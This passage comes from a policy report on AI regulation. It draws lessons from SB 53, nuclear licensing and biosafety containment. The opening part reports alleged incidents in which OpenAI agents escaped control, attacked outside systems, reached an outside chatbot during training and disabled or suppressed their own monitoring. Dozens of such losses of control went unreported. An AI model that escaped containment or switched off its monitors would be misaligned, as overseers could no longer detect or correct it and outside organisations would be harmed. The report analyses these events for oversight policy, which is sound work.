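Bypassing a paywall is far less serious than entering a health database, so a simple count of these cases is a poor measure of danger. The cases do show that the problem extended beyond one company and one badly run test.

The Australian case, which involved the public health insurance scheme Medicare, shows how long an outside organisation may have to wait to learn the facts. The case became public two months after OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face attack. A short reporting deadline might not have helped much, because California's deadline runs from when the developer discovers an incident. If a company takes months to go through its records, the deadline starts months late. SB 53 also sends the report to California's emergency office, but the people who most needed to know were in Australia.

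OpenAI tightened its security after July, but on 20 September another agent allegedly escaped during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. According to the state's account, which no court has tested, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers stepped in. Detecting the escape within minutes was much better than hearing about an attack from the victim days later, but containment had still failed, and the company had no automatic way to stop the run.

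This bears on Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that companies learn from early failures. One escape to a chatbot is probably not serious enough to refute that argument, but the escape came about two months after the attack on Hugging Face. Early in October OpenAI also reported that some agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A company can't rely on detecting trouble quickly if its models can disable the monitoring.

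### How much the companies left out

California alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. By the time the state sued, the company had publicly reported 27 such incidents, so the public knew of about a third at most. Losing control of an agent doesn't mean it attacked anyone, and some of the unreported cases may have been trivial. Outsiders can't tell because, according to the state, OpenAI has refused to give detailed information about all of them.

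The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI replies that it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a separate demand by 15 states for answers from the company.

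A law-enforcement investigation revealed the figure of 80. OpenAI had published far more about the attack than the law required, including reports by outside investigators, but its disclosures did not include this basic number. Voluntary disclosure can be detailed about one famous incident and still give a poor idea of how often such incidents happen.

### SB 53's first year

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the state's disclosure law.

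The law's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. According to Regulatory Oversight (2025), it includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised and a loss of control that kills or injures someone. It also includes a model deceptively getting round its developer's controls, but only if this happens outside testing and significantly increases the risk of catastrophe. The July attack injured nobody and arose from a test, which probably explains Snow's answer. A government that wants to learn from small failures before there is a large one needs a lower threshold.

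Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 after the veto of his broader SB 1047, regards settling for the narrower law as a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, but in August the company asked California to make developers monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also asked for stronger security throughout development.

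SB 53 has had more success with frameworks. The Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. This looks like an effect of the law, since xAI scored badly on nearly everything else and had little other reason to write more. But the reviewers found that some of the new frameworks lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

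The public can't yet judge the reporting system. According to ZwillGen, the emergency office doesn't have to start publishing anonymised totals of critical incidents until 1 January 2027. Companies may have reported incidents that haven't been made public, or none at all.

Critics can also use the law to hold a company to its own framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The group said the model had reached the "high" threshold and that OpenAI appeared to have released it without those safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). This remains an allegation. Before SB 53, a company that did not follow its own framework risked only embarrassment, unless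 it had misled someone illegally. It now also risks a fine, if the state can prove what the framework required.

There is no public sign that the attorney general has sought a penalty under SB 53. The front page of his complaint against OpenAI instead cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The unfair competition law prohibits unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices, so the state can rely on its allegation that OpenAI gave misleading assurances that it tested its models under strict control.

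In the suit, the state is asking for penalties of $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation it proves. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the total would be $400,000, which would hardly matter to a company of OpenAI's size. A court might count differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices. The state's request for an order changing how OpenAI tests models is more important. If granted, the order would amount to substantive oversight by a judge, but four months or more after the event and without a standing staff of experts.

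Even so, the suit supports one argument for minimal oversight, that existing law already applies to AI developers. It also shows the limits of that argument. The attorney general's office announced its investigation in September, about two months after the attack, and sued in November. The state still says it doesn't know how many similar incidents there were.

### Restraint that no law required

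Developers have voluntarily taken several steps that were burdensome or risky for them. Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos in the spring, although no American law required it to, and later offered outside evaluators permanent access. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI paused some of its training, continued to search its records for earlier cases, and notified organisations affected by its agents. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five leading companies answered the Future of Life Institute's survey for the first time in late 2025. They did so although they could expect the institute to read their answers critically.

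This is hard to explain by legal compulsion alone. Companies have their own reasons to be careful. They don't want to lose control of their models, frighten customers or give legislators an argument for stricter rules. These motives were probably strongest in the months after July, when companies were under close scrutiny. They did not prevent the attack, though, and a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes. It can also drop a written pledge, as Anthropic's policy change in February shows.

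The record can't show how much better the companies would have behaved under strict law, because no frontier developer has worked under a licensing system or compulsory safety audits. An inspector might have found OpenAI's gaps in monitoring, or might have checked only paperwork and missed them. A rise in reported incidents also doesn't prove that companies became more careless, since models became more capable during the year and the companies looked harder for incidents after July. A firm that never searches its records has nothing to report, so the firms that disclose the most can appear the most dangerous.

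Illinois will provide the first American evidence on compulsory audits in 2028. The audits will probably cover all the large developers at once, so researchers will have to compare the same companies before and after the audits begin, even though the models will also be changing during that time.

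## Nuclear power: strict licensing, safety and cost

American nuclear power companies have needed a licence since the 1950s, while no frontier AI developer has ever needed one. The nuclear industry has the longest record of oversight at grade 4, and researchers have measured its safety and cost.

### From state monopoly to licensed companies

American nuclear regulation began at grade 5. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a virtual government monopoly and left no room for commercial use, according to a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) history of the agency's origins. Congress relaxed this control in 1954 by replacing the act with one that let private companies build and run reactors under licence.

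The 1954 law made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both encouraging nuclear power and regulating its safety. NRC's *History* calls this a difficult goal, especially in a new industry. Congress separated the two tasks in 1974 and made the new NRC responsible only for protecting the public adequately in the civilian use of nuclear energy.

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because private insurers would not cover the full damage from a reactor accident, and companies would not build reactors without insurance. Under the current version, each plant's owner buys about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute up to about $165 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The companies owe nothing beyond that amount, and Congress decides what to do.

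As Shavell's theory predicts, the liability cap weakens companies' incentive to prevent the largest accidents. In 2016, Japan's government estimated the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident at ¥21.5 trillion, more than ten times the American pool, although over a third of the estimate was for dismantling the plant. The United States accepted weak liability for the worst accidents and relied on strict licensing to prevent them.

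### How a reactor gets and keeps its licence

Under the original system, a company needs a construction permit before it builds a reactor and an operating licence before it runs one. Since 1989, companies can also apply for a single combined licence and refer to a design the NRC has already certified. NRC engineers review the application, an independent committee of experts advises on safety, and members of the public can contest the licence at a hearing.

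Oversight continues after a plant opens. NRC inspectors work permanently at each site, like the embedded evaluators Amodei proposes, but the NRC can fine the operator or shut the plant down.

Reactor designers rely on defence in depth, which means placing several barriers between a hazard and the public so that no single failure can cause a disaster. The fuel sits in sealed metal tubes, inside a thick steel vessel, inside a containment building of steel and concrete. Backup pumps and generators can cool the fuel if the normal system fails. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted in 1979, the containment held and very little radiation escaped. The Soviet reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 had no comparable containment building.

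Engineers estimate how well these barriers work using probabilistic risk assessment. They list the events that could start an accident and multiply the frequency of each by the chance that every safeguard then fails. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, its generators then fail one time in 100, and its staff fail to restore cooling one time in 20. The reactor core would then be damaged once in 40,000 years (1/20 × 1/100 × 1/20). Adding the frequencies of all such sequences gives the plant's total core damage frequency.

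Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one is calculated assuming the earlier failures have already happened. A flood that cuts off outside power may also disable the generators, in which case the factor of 100 no longer applies.

### How safe is safe enough?

In 1986 the NRC did something legislators rarely do and published numbers for acceptable risk. The general aim was that individuals should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health", as the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) reported. The NRC then set two measurable goals:

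- For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of death from all other accidents.
- For the population near a plant, the risk of fatal cancer from its operation should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the cancer risk from all other causes.

An average American has roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the first goal, 0.1 per cent of that risk, is about 1 in 2 million. Many in the industry had argued for 1 per cent. Because engineers can't observe risks this small, the NRC also uses a working target of less than one damaged core per 10,000 years of reactor operation.

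The goals are policy, not regulation, so a plant doesn't break the law by missing them. They mainly influence what the NRC demands of existing plants. To impose a new requirement that goes beyond adequate protection, NRC staff have to show that it would substantially improve safety and that the benefit justifies the cost. This is close to the break-even test described earlier, and some of its terms can be estimated from real data.

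Estimates of accident risk are still shaky. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the NRC, compared two Tennessee plants, Sequoyah and Watts Bar, that have the same design and owner. In the original calculations, an accident was about 13 times more likely at Watts Bar than at Sequoyah, but in later ones it was only twice as likely. The plants were nearly identical, so most of the original gap probably came from the analysts' methods.

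The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima severely damaged five cores, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. That rate is higher than the NRC's target, but the comparison is rough because three of the five cores were at Fukushima and the Chernobyl design would not have got an American licence.

### Deaths compared with coal and gas

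*Electricity Generation and Health* (Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson, The Lancet, 2007) compares the health effects of European power sources. *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* (Hannah Ritchie, Our World in Data, 2020) combines the first paper's figures for fossil fuels with a later count of nuclear deaths. A terawatt-hour is about as much electricity as 150,000 Europeans use in a year.

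| Source of electricity | Deaths per terawatt-hour, from accidents and air pollution |
|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 |
| Gas | 2.8 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |

The nuclear figure includes Chernobyl and Fukushima, but estimates of Chernobyl's eventual death toll vary widely. The World Health Organization projected up to about 9,000 cancer deaths in the most contaminated parts of the former Soviet Union. Adding all of them would raise the nuclear figure to around 0.1, still far below gas. The coal figure would be too high for a modern plant with good filters.

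Strict licensing does not fully explain nuclear power's safety record. Even a loosely regulated reactor produces no smoke, and there is no group of similar countries with unregulated reactors for comparison. The contrast between Three Mile Island and Chernobyl suggests that required barriers saved lives, but these were only two accidents, in very different reactors.

The table also shows that delaying a reactor can lead to deaths. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year. If a regulator holds it up for a year and a coal plant of the European type supplies that electricity instead, about 200 people die as a result, compared with about 20 if gas is used.

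### Did safety rules make reactors expensive?

American reactors became far more expensive during the 1970s and 1980s, while the NRC was adding requirements. The timing suggests that the requirements caused the increase but does not prove it.

For *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Energy Policy, 2016), Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 per cent of all those built worldwide. American costs rose steeply, starting before the Three Mile Island accident. Costs elsewhere rose much less, and in South Korea they fell by about half between 1971 and 2008. They concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

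Jonathan Koomey, Nathan Hultman and Arnulf Grubler objected in a 2017 reply in the same journal that the study used cherry-picked data and included early demonstration reactors that distorted the trends. They also criticised its use of "overnight" costs, which leave out interest by treating a reactor as if it were built in one night. When a company waits three extra years for an inspector's approval, most of the added cost is interest, so overnight costs leave out much of the harm that slow regulation does.

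Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues examined the causes more directly in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Joule, 2020). They broke the cost of American plants into components and traced why each one changed. "Soft" costs such as supervising workers accounted for over half of the rise between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building, a safety structure, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, but safety rules explained only part of the increase. At recent plants, labour productivity was up to 13 times lower than the industry had expected.

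These results count against the claim that safety rules explain most of the increase, but they don't show that regulation played no part. Supervisors spend some of their time producing records for inspectors or having work redone to satisfy them, so it is hard to put a single figure on regulation's share.

The newest American reactors, two units at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, received their combined licence in 2012 and opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the planned cost. Faster approval wouldn't have prevented these problems, which arose after the licence was granted. Rules that changed during construction were a bigger problem for older plants, because builders had to tear out finished work. For a company planning a large investment, a strict rule that stays the same may cost less than a milder one that keeps changing.

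### Harm from closing reactors

After the Fukushima accident, Japan shut down all its reactors and burned more imported fossil fuel, which raised electricity prices. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi compared how electricity use and deaths changed in regions where prices rose by different amounts. Where prices rose more, people used less electricity, and more of them died in very cold weather.

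Higher electricity prices after Japan shut down its nuclear plants caused an estimated 1,280 deaths or more from 2011 to 2014 in the country's 21 largest cities, which hold 28 per cent of its population. By comparison, 1,232 deaths were attributed to the Fukushima accident itself, mainly through the evacuation. The first figure covers only those cities, so the national toll from the shutdown was probably much higher.

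Germany closed more than half of its nuclear capacity between 2011 and 2017. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha trained a statistical model on hourly power plant records to estimate what would have happened without the closures. They found that coal plants and imports mostly replaced the lost electricity. A 2019 version of the paper estimated about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. The 2022 published version put the total cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, most of it from those deaths.

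Both studies support Sunstein's warning that precaution creates its own risks. But they are about closing working reactors and don't show that the tests those reactors had passed were too strict. The German total also depends on an estimate of how many deaths a given amount of pollution causes, which the economists took from other research.

### When the regulator was too close to the industry

Japan had a nuclear licensing system before the 2011 Fukushima accident, but the parliament's inquiry found that the system had failed. The *Official Report of the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012) called the accident "profoundly manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO).

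The safety agency belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. According to the inquiry, the agency and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could leave the plant without any electricity. TEPCO put off the necessary work, and the agency didn't insist on it. Regulators had earlier decided that plants need not prepare for a long blackout, and had asked the operators to help write the justification.

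On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and the tsunami then flooded most of the backup generators and electrical equipment. Three reactors melted down. Japan formally had grade 4 oversight, but companies could negotiate away the expensive requirements. Japan set up a more independent regulator the following year.

The American regulator, the NRC, made a similar mistake in 2001, when it let the owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio delay an inspection shutdown by several weeks. Workers then discovered that acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only about a centimetre of lining to hold the pressure. The NRC's inspector general found that concern about the owner's finances had influenced the decision to allow the delay.

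### Peer review with a regulator behind it

After Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. Its teams, which include staff borrowed from other plants, visit each site for about two weeks, watch people at work and give the plant a grade. The reports are confidential, but INPO's president announced the grades to the assembled chief executives. A poor grade could also raise a company's insurance premiums.

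Joseph Rees, a political scientist, explained why companies accepted this in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). An accident at one plant could turn the public against them all, so every company had a reason to worry about the worst one. Price-Anderson gives them another, since every owner would have to help pay for the damage. Emergency shutdowns fell from around seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. The NRC was tightening its own rules in the same years, so INPO probably deserves only part of the credit.

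The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows the limits of peer pressure. INPO had criticised its management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators were sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to close. INPO then told the owner's board that its recovery plans were inadequate, and the top executives left. Rees concluded that INPO's influence depended on the NRC.

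No official can back the White House accord on AI with the threat of suspending a developer's licence. AI developers do share the motive that Rees identified, because an attack by one company's agents prompts new bills aimed at all of them. But they compete far more directly than American electricity companies did in the 1980s, when most had a local monopoly, so they have more reason to keep safety problems secret from one another.

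### The attempt to speed up licensing

Congress and President Trump have both decided that American nuclear licensing is too slow. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 reduced licensing fees and offered prizes for new technology (Broadband Breakfast, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework*, 2026). It also told the NRC to work more efficiently.

Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 went further, giving the NRC 18 months to rewrite all its regulations, according to POWER's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026). The NRC would have to decide on new reactors within 18 months and on extending the life of existing ones within 12, and weigh economic and national security benefits alongside safety. The order says that the government authorised 133 civilian reactors between 1954 and 1978, but that only two new ones have entered commercial operation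 since.

The NRC had until 23 November 2026 to rewrite its rules. In March it said it was on target (Nuclear News, *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline*, 2026). By September its own schedule showed that the most important rules would be late, according to *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which supports advanced reactors.

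| Position in early December 2026 | Main rules under the order |
|---|---|
| Final | Simpler mandatory hearings (April); reuse of safety data from government test reactors (October); deadlines for contested hearings (November) |
| Published, but open to objections until 17 December | A narrower role for the expert safety committee |
| Planned for January and February 2027 | Security; microreactors; environmental review; radiation protection; reactor licensing, safety oversight and siting |

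The new deadlines apply to contested hearings announced on or after 3 December. The NRC expects to finish most of them within about 11 to 13.5 months and the simplest in under six months, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). Hearings can now go ahead before the staff finish their technical review. Applicants must still meet the same standards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026).

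The NRC's October rule lets companies reuse test results from reactors that the energy and defence departments have authorised. Critics feared that secret military data would avoid independent review, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The NRC replied that it would still judge every application itself, and added text saying that safety standards had not changed.

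Part 53, a separate set of rules for advanced reactors, became final in March. Congress had asked for it in 2019, before the order. It makes probabilistic risk assessment central to deciding which equipment is safety-critical, whereas older rules mostly prescribe the equipment. Campbell (2026) also notes in *Navigating Nuclear* that Part 53 no longer uses the phrase "as low as reasonably achievable", the traditional standard for radiation doses. Whether the NRC will abandon that standard for other plants depends on the radiation rule due in February.

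By May 2026, before most of these changes, the NRC had approved its first commercial advanced reactor in decades and renewed one plant's licence in under 12 months, a record. This suggests that some of the earlier delay came from how the agency managed its work, and that firm deadlines could reduce such delays without weakening safety standards. Nobody can yet say whether the reactors will be cheaper.

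Other changes could weaken the regulator. Trump dismissed a commissioner in June 2025, and the White House now reviews the NRC's draft rules before the public sees them. That review takes 70 days on average, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026). Staff have also been leaving, and Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the losses were among "the very senior, most experienced folks", FedScoop reported. The proposed budget for 2027 would remove nearly 200 more posts. An agency with fewer experts and shorter deadlines may approve reactors that it would once have questioned. Serious accidents are so rare that such an error might not show for decades.

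The expert safety committee would also lose its power to recommend new rules to the commission and stop regularly reviewing safety research, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The NRC expects this to save at most about $390,000 a year, far less than the cost of even a minor reactor accident.

### What carries over to AI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once suggested a Nuclear Regulatory Commission for AI. Klyman and Piliero (2024), who recall the suggestion in *AI and the A-bomb*, think the differences between the technologies outweigh the similarities. Both depend on physical inputs that few suppliers make, processed uranium for nuclear technology and advanced chips for AI. But a trained model can be copied, unlike a reactor.

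A reactor also has one purpose, to make heat for electricity, so a regulator can measure its benefit in terawatt-hours and compare it with coal. A frontier model has many uses, and a regulator that delays it has no obvious way to measure what people lose. The effect of a delay also depends on what people use in the meantime. It might be a slightly weaker model from the same company, in which case users would lose little, or a foreign model that no American official has tested.

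Engineers know that a reactor fails when its core overheats. Instruments record the overheating, and the physics doesn't change from year to year. Engineers also have decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail. The NRC examines minor events and calculates how likely each was to have led to core damage, so it can learn without waiting for an accident. AI developers have started to accumulate minor events too, including the 80 losses of control that California attributes to OpenAI, but nobody has a comparable way to calculate how close any of them came to a catastrophe. A new model may also fail differently from the last one.

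Defence in depth is also harder to apply to AI because an AI system, unlike a valve in a reactor, may look for ways round the next safeguard. OpenAI has reported agents that could switch off the monitoring meant to catch them, so the failure of one safeguard may make the failure of another much more likely. Multiplying the small failure probabilities of each safeguard would then understate the risk, as it would have at Fukushima. Regulators could write an AI safety goal based on the NRC's 0.1 per cent, but no one could currently show that a model met it.

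The institutional lessons of nuclear regulation also apply to AI, despite the technical differences. One is to keep safety regulation separate from industry promotion. The FRONTIER Act doesn't do this, because it gives the new regulator's job to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American industry. Another lesson is to match oversight to the pace of the technology. An eighteen-month review is quick for a reactor that may run for 60 years, but several generations of AI models can appear in that time. Permanent inspectors with the power to stop work would suit AI better than a long review of each model.

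In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) argues that the right precedent depends on how AI develops. International arrangements like those for nuclear technology may suit AI if dangerous systems need vast resources and equipment that governments can monitor. He thinks genetic engineering is the better precedent if such systems become cheap and widely available.

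## Biological research: containment levels, permits and laboratory accidents

Scientists proposed the first rules for genetic engineering before it had caused any known accident. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The group worried, for example, that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might spread cancer. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California and concluded that most of the work could go ahead with precautions matched to its estimated risk.

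The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, turned these conclusions into guidelines in 1976. The guidelines banned some experiments and set four levels of physical containment for others. Riskier experiments also had to use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside a laboratory. Institutions that took NIH money had to comply, but private companies did not have to.

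NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978 as evidence came in, and by the early 1980s most experiments no longer needed special containment. In one experiment, government scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into gut bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus.

So a regulator can start with strict rules and give up control within a few years. This was easier for NIH because an experiment could test the feared harm directly and the agency could revise its guidelines without waiting for Congress.

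### The four biosafety levels

Laboratories that handle microbes now use four biosafety levels (BSL). Each level keeps the precautions of the one below and adds more.

| Level | Typical microbes | Practices | Equipment | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Ones that don't make healthy adults ill | Hand washing, no eating | Coats and gloves as needed | Ordinary laboratory with a sink |
| BSL-2 | Salmonella | Restricted access, training, care with needles | Safety cabinet for work that may splash or create airborne droplets | Self-closing doors, a means of sterilising waste |
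| BSL-3 | Tuberculosis, SARS | Tighter access control, health monitoring of staff | All open work in a cabinet, respirators where needed | Two sets of doors, air that flows inwards and leaves without recirculating |
| BSL-4 | Ebola, smallpox | Change of clothes on entry, shower on exit | Sealed cabinets, or full-body suits with their own air supply | Separate building or isolated zone, filtered air, sterilised waste water |

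A safety cabinet is a ventilated box that draws air away from the worker and filters it. The containment levels come from a manual published by NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The manual is only advice, but many funders and regulators require laboratories to follow it. Where there is too little data to judge a risk, the manual recommends a cautious approach.

The highest containment level, BSL-4, is expensive. The National Academies' *Biosecurity Challenges of the Global Expansion of High-Containment Biological Laboratories* (2012) describes an animal health laboratory in Geelong, Australia, that cost A$200 million to build in 1985 and would have cost A$650 million to A$700 million to replace. It employed 60 full-time engineers. Only 100 of its 15,000 square metres of laboratory space were at BSL-4, apart from two animal rooms. Staff could not live on farms,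 and nobody within five kilometres could keep cattle, sheep or pigs.

Strict containment does not always reassure people who live nearby. The Geelong laboratory was meant for work on foot-and-mouth disease, but farmers' opposition kept the virus out. The National Academies also list four laboratories, including ones in Boston and Tokyo, that local opposition had kept from operating at BSL-4.

### Permits for the most dangerous pathogens

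The United States also licenses work with particular pathogens and toxins, known as select agents. Congress first acted in 1996 because it feared that people could obtain them too easily, according to *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation*. The early rules mainly covered transfers between laboratories. After someone mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in 2001, killing five people, Congress also restricted who could possess the agents.

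Laboratories that hold listed agents such as Ebola virus or ricin are now under grade 4 oversight. A laboratory must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, run by the CDC and the Department of Agriculture, before it can hold an agent. It must say who will handle the agent, where and for what purpose, and then pass an inspection. The FBI checks each person's records every three years. Some experiments, such as making certain pathogens resistant to drugs, need separate permission.

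At the end of 2024 the programme covered 230 organisations and 8,902 approved people. It carried out 196 inspections that year, some of them unannounced. An organisation with serious faults must correct them within 30 days or agree a longer plan, or it risks losing its registration. The programme did not suspend or revoke any registrations in 2024. It takes the small number of problems as evidence of good compliance, but lenient inspections could produce the same figures.

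The FBI's checks led the programme to refuse access to 18 people in 2024, seven because they were in the country unlawfully and six because of serious criminal convictions. Such checks can't reveal what someone with a clean record intends to do. A records check would probably not have stopped the anthrax letters, which the FBI concluded came from Bruce Ivins, a US Army scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines and who died before he could stand trial.

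### How often containment fails

*Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) reports 309 people infected in laboratories, eight of whom died, and 16 escapes of a pathogen from containment. The figures come from a search of journals, databases and news reports.

A single type of salmonella caused half of the infections, and many of those cases occurred in teaching and hospital laboratories. Only three infections involved pathogens in the highest risk group, partly because few people work with them, so the low count does not show that BSL-4 laboratories are safer per hour of work.

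Procedural errors, such as poor training or careless handling, caused 69 per cent of the infections and ten of the 16 escapes. One escape had an engineering cause, and the reports gave no cause for the other five. The largest escape infected 10,528 people with brucellosis, a disease normally caught from livestock, after a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant in 2019.

These are minimum figures, because few countries require laboratories to report accidents, according to Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*. The United States accounts for 238 of the 309 infections, probably because American laboratories report more. A newer review, *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* by Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, found 712 infections between 2000 and 2024, more than twice as many over a period only three years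 longer. The totals therefore seem to depend heavily on how researchers search.

American select-agent reports give a better idea of how often something goes wrong, because laboratories must immediately report every release, even a harmless one. A release means a worker was exposed or the agent got past its first barrier, such as a safety cabinet. Laboratories reported 639 releases from 2004 to 2010, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. Eleven of them, or about one in 58, led to infections. None of the infections was fatal, and nobody passed the infection on.

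In 2024, laboratories notified the Federal Select Agent Program of 273 releases, none of which made anyone ill.

| | Registered organisations | Unregistered laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Releases reported | 83 | 190 |
| People given medical checks or treatment | 69 | 876 |

Most unregistered laboratories come across a select agent by accident. For example, a hospital technician works on a patient's blood at an open bench before anyone knows it contains brucella. These laboratories accounted for 93 per cent of the people who needed medical attention. The figures can't show how much registration itself reduces exposure, because a registered laboratory also knows what it is handling.

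Releases seem to result more often from how people use safety equipment than from its failure. An official breakdown of one year's releases, reported by the conservative group Judicial Watch, attributes 138 to handling agents outside a safety cabinet or similar equipment and nine to equipment failure.

The programme reports no laboratory worker deaths from regulated work since it began in 2003. But in 2009 Malcolm Casadaban, a geneticist at the University of Chicago, died after working with a weakened strain of plague that the rules exempted. The strain had lost much of its ability to take up iron, which made it harmless to most people, but Casadaban had an undiagnosed condition that overloads the body with iron. The official record is accurate, but it omits this death, which was caused by a mistaken belief that the strain was safe.

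### Smallpox in Birmingham, 1978

On 24 August 1978 doctors in Birmingham, England, diagnosed smallpox in Janet Parker, a medical photographer whose studio was one floor above the University of Birmingham's smallpox laboratory. The world's last natural case had occurred in Somalia ten months earlier. Parker died on 11 September. Her mother caught the disease but recovered.

*Report of the Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox* (Shooter, 1980), the official inquiry's report, considered whether the virus had travelled through the air, on a person or on contaminated equipment, but reached no definite conclusion about how the outbreak occurred. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, prosecuted the university, which denied that it was at fault, and magistrates dismissed the case. Nobody has therefore established whether the building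 or the laboratory's procedures failed.

The failure of supervision is clearer. The government's expert advisers on dangerous pathogens wanted smallpox laboratories to have airlocks, filtered air, showers and sterilised waste. *On the results of laboratory accidents* (Medical Independent, 2021) points out that the Birmingham laboratory had none of these, although its head, Henry Bedson, was one of the advisers. The advisers had still recommended approving it. The government later chose four of the inquiry's six investigators from the same advisory group.

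Britain had also had a warning in 1973, when smallpox from a London laboratory led to two deaths. A public inquiry had then recommended safety improvements.

### SARS in Beijing, 2004

In the spring of 2004, two researchers at China's National Institute of Virology in Beijing fell ill with SARS, a severe lung disease that had killed 774 people the year before. One researcher's mother died after caring for her, and a nurse fell ill, according to UN News' *Human transmission of SARS in latest cases broken, UN health agency says*. CDC's *SARS Update* (2004) links five more cases to the nurse. The authorities quarantined hundreds of people.

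The institute had a BSL-3 laboratory for SARS. Researchers there treated some of the virus to make it harmless, then used it in an ordinary laboratory without testing whether the treatment had worked. All the infected workers had been in that ordinary laboratory. According to Infection Control Today's *Investigation China's recent SARS outbreak yields important lessons* (2004), the World Health Organization (WHO) considered this the most likely cause of the infections but could not fully exclude others.

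If the WHO was right, the procedure for killing the virus failed, and the BSL-3 laboratory's doors and filters made no difference because the researchers carried the live virus out, thinking it was dead.

Supervision was also weak. Blood tests later suggested that two other workers had caught SARS in February without anyone noticing, which is probably why Blacksell and colleagues count 11 cases instead of nine. Proper health monitoring might have revealed the problem two months earlier. The WHO recommended a system for accrediting laboratories and an independent body to investigate accidents. It also praised how quickly China traced people's contacts once the outbreak was known.

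### Foot-and-mouth disease at Pirbright, 2007

In August 2007 foot-and-mouth disease, a highly contagious infection of livestock, broke out on farms in Surrey, England. Investigators traced it to nearby Pirbright, where a public research institute and the vaccine manufacturer Merial both worked with the virus.

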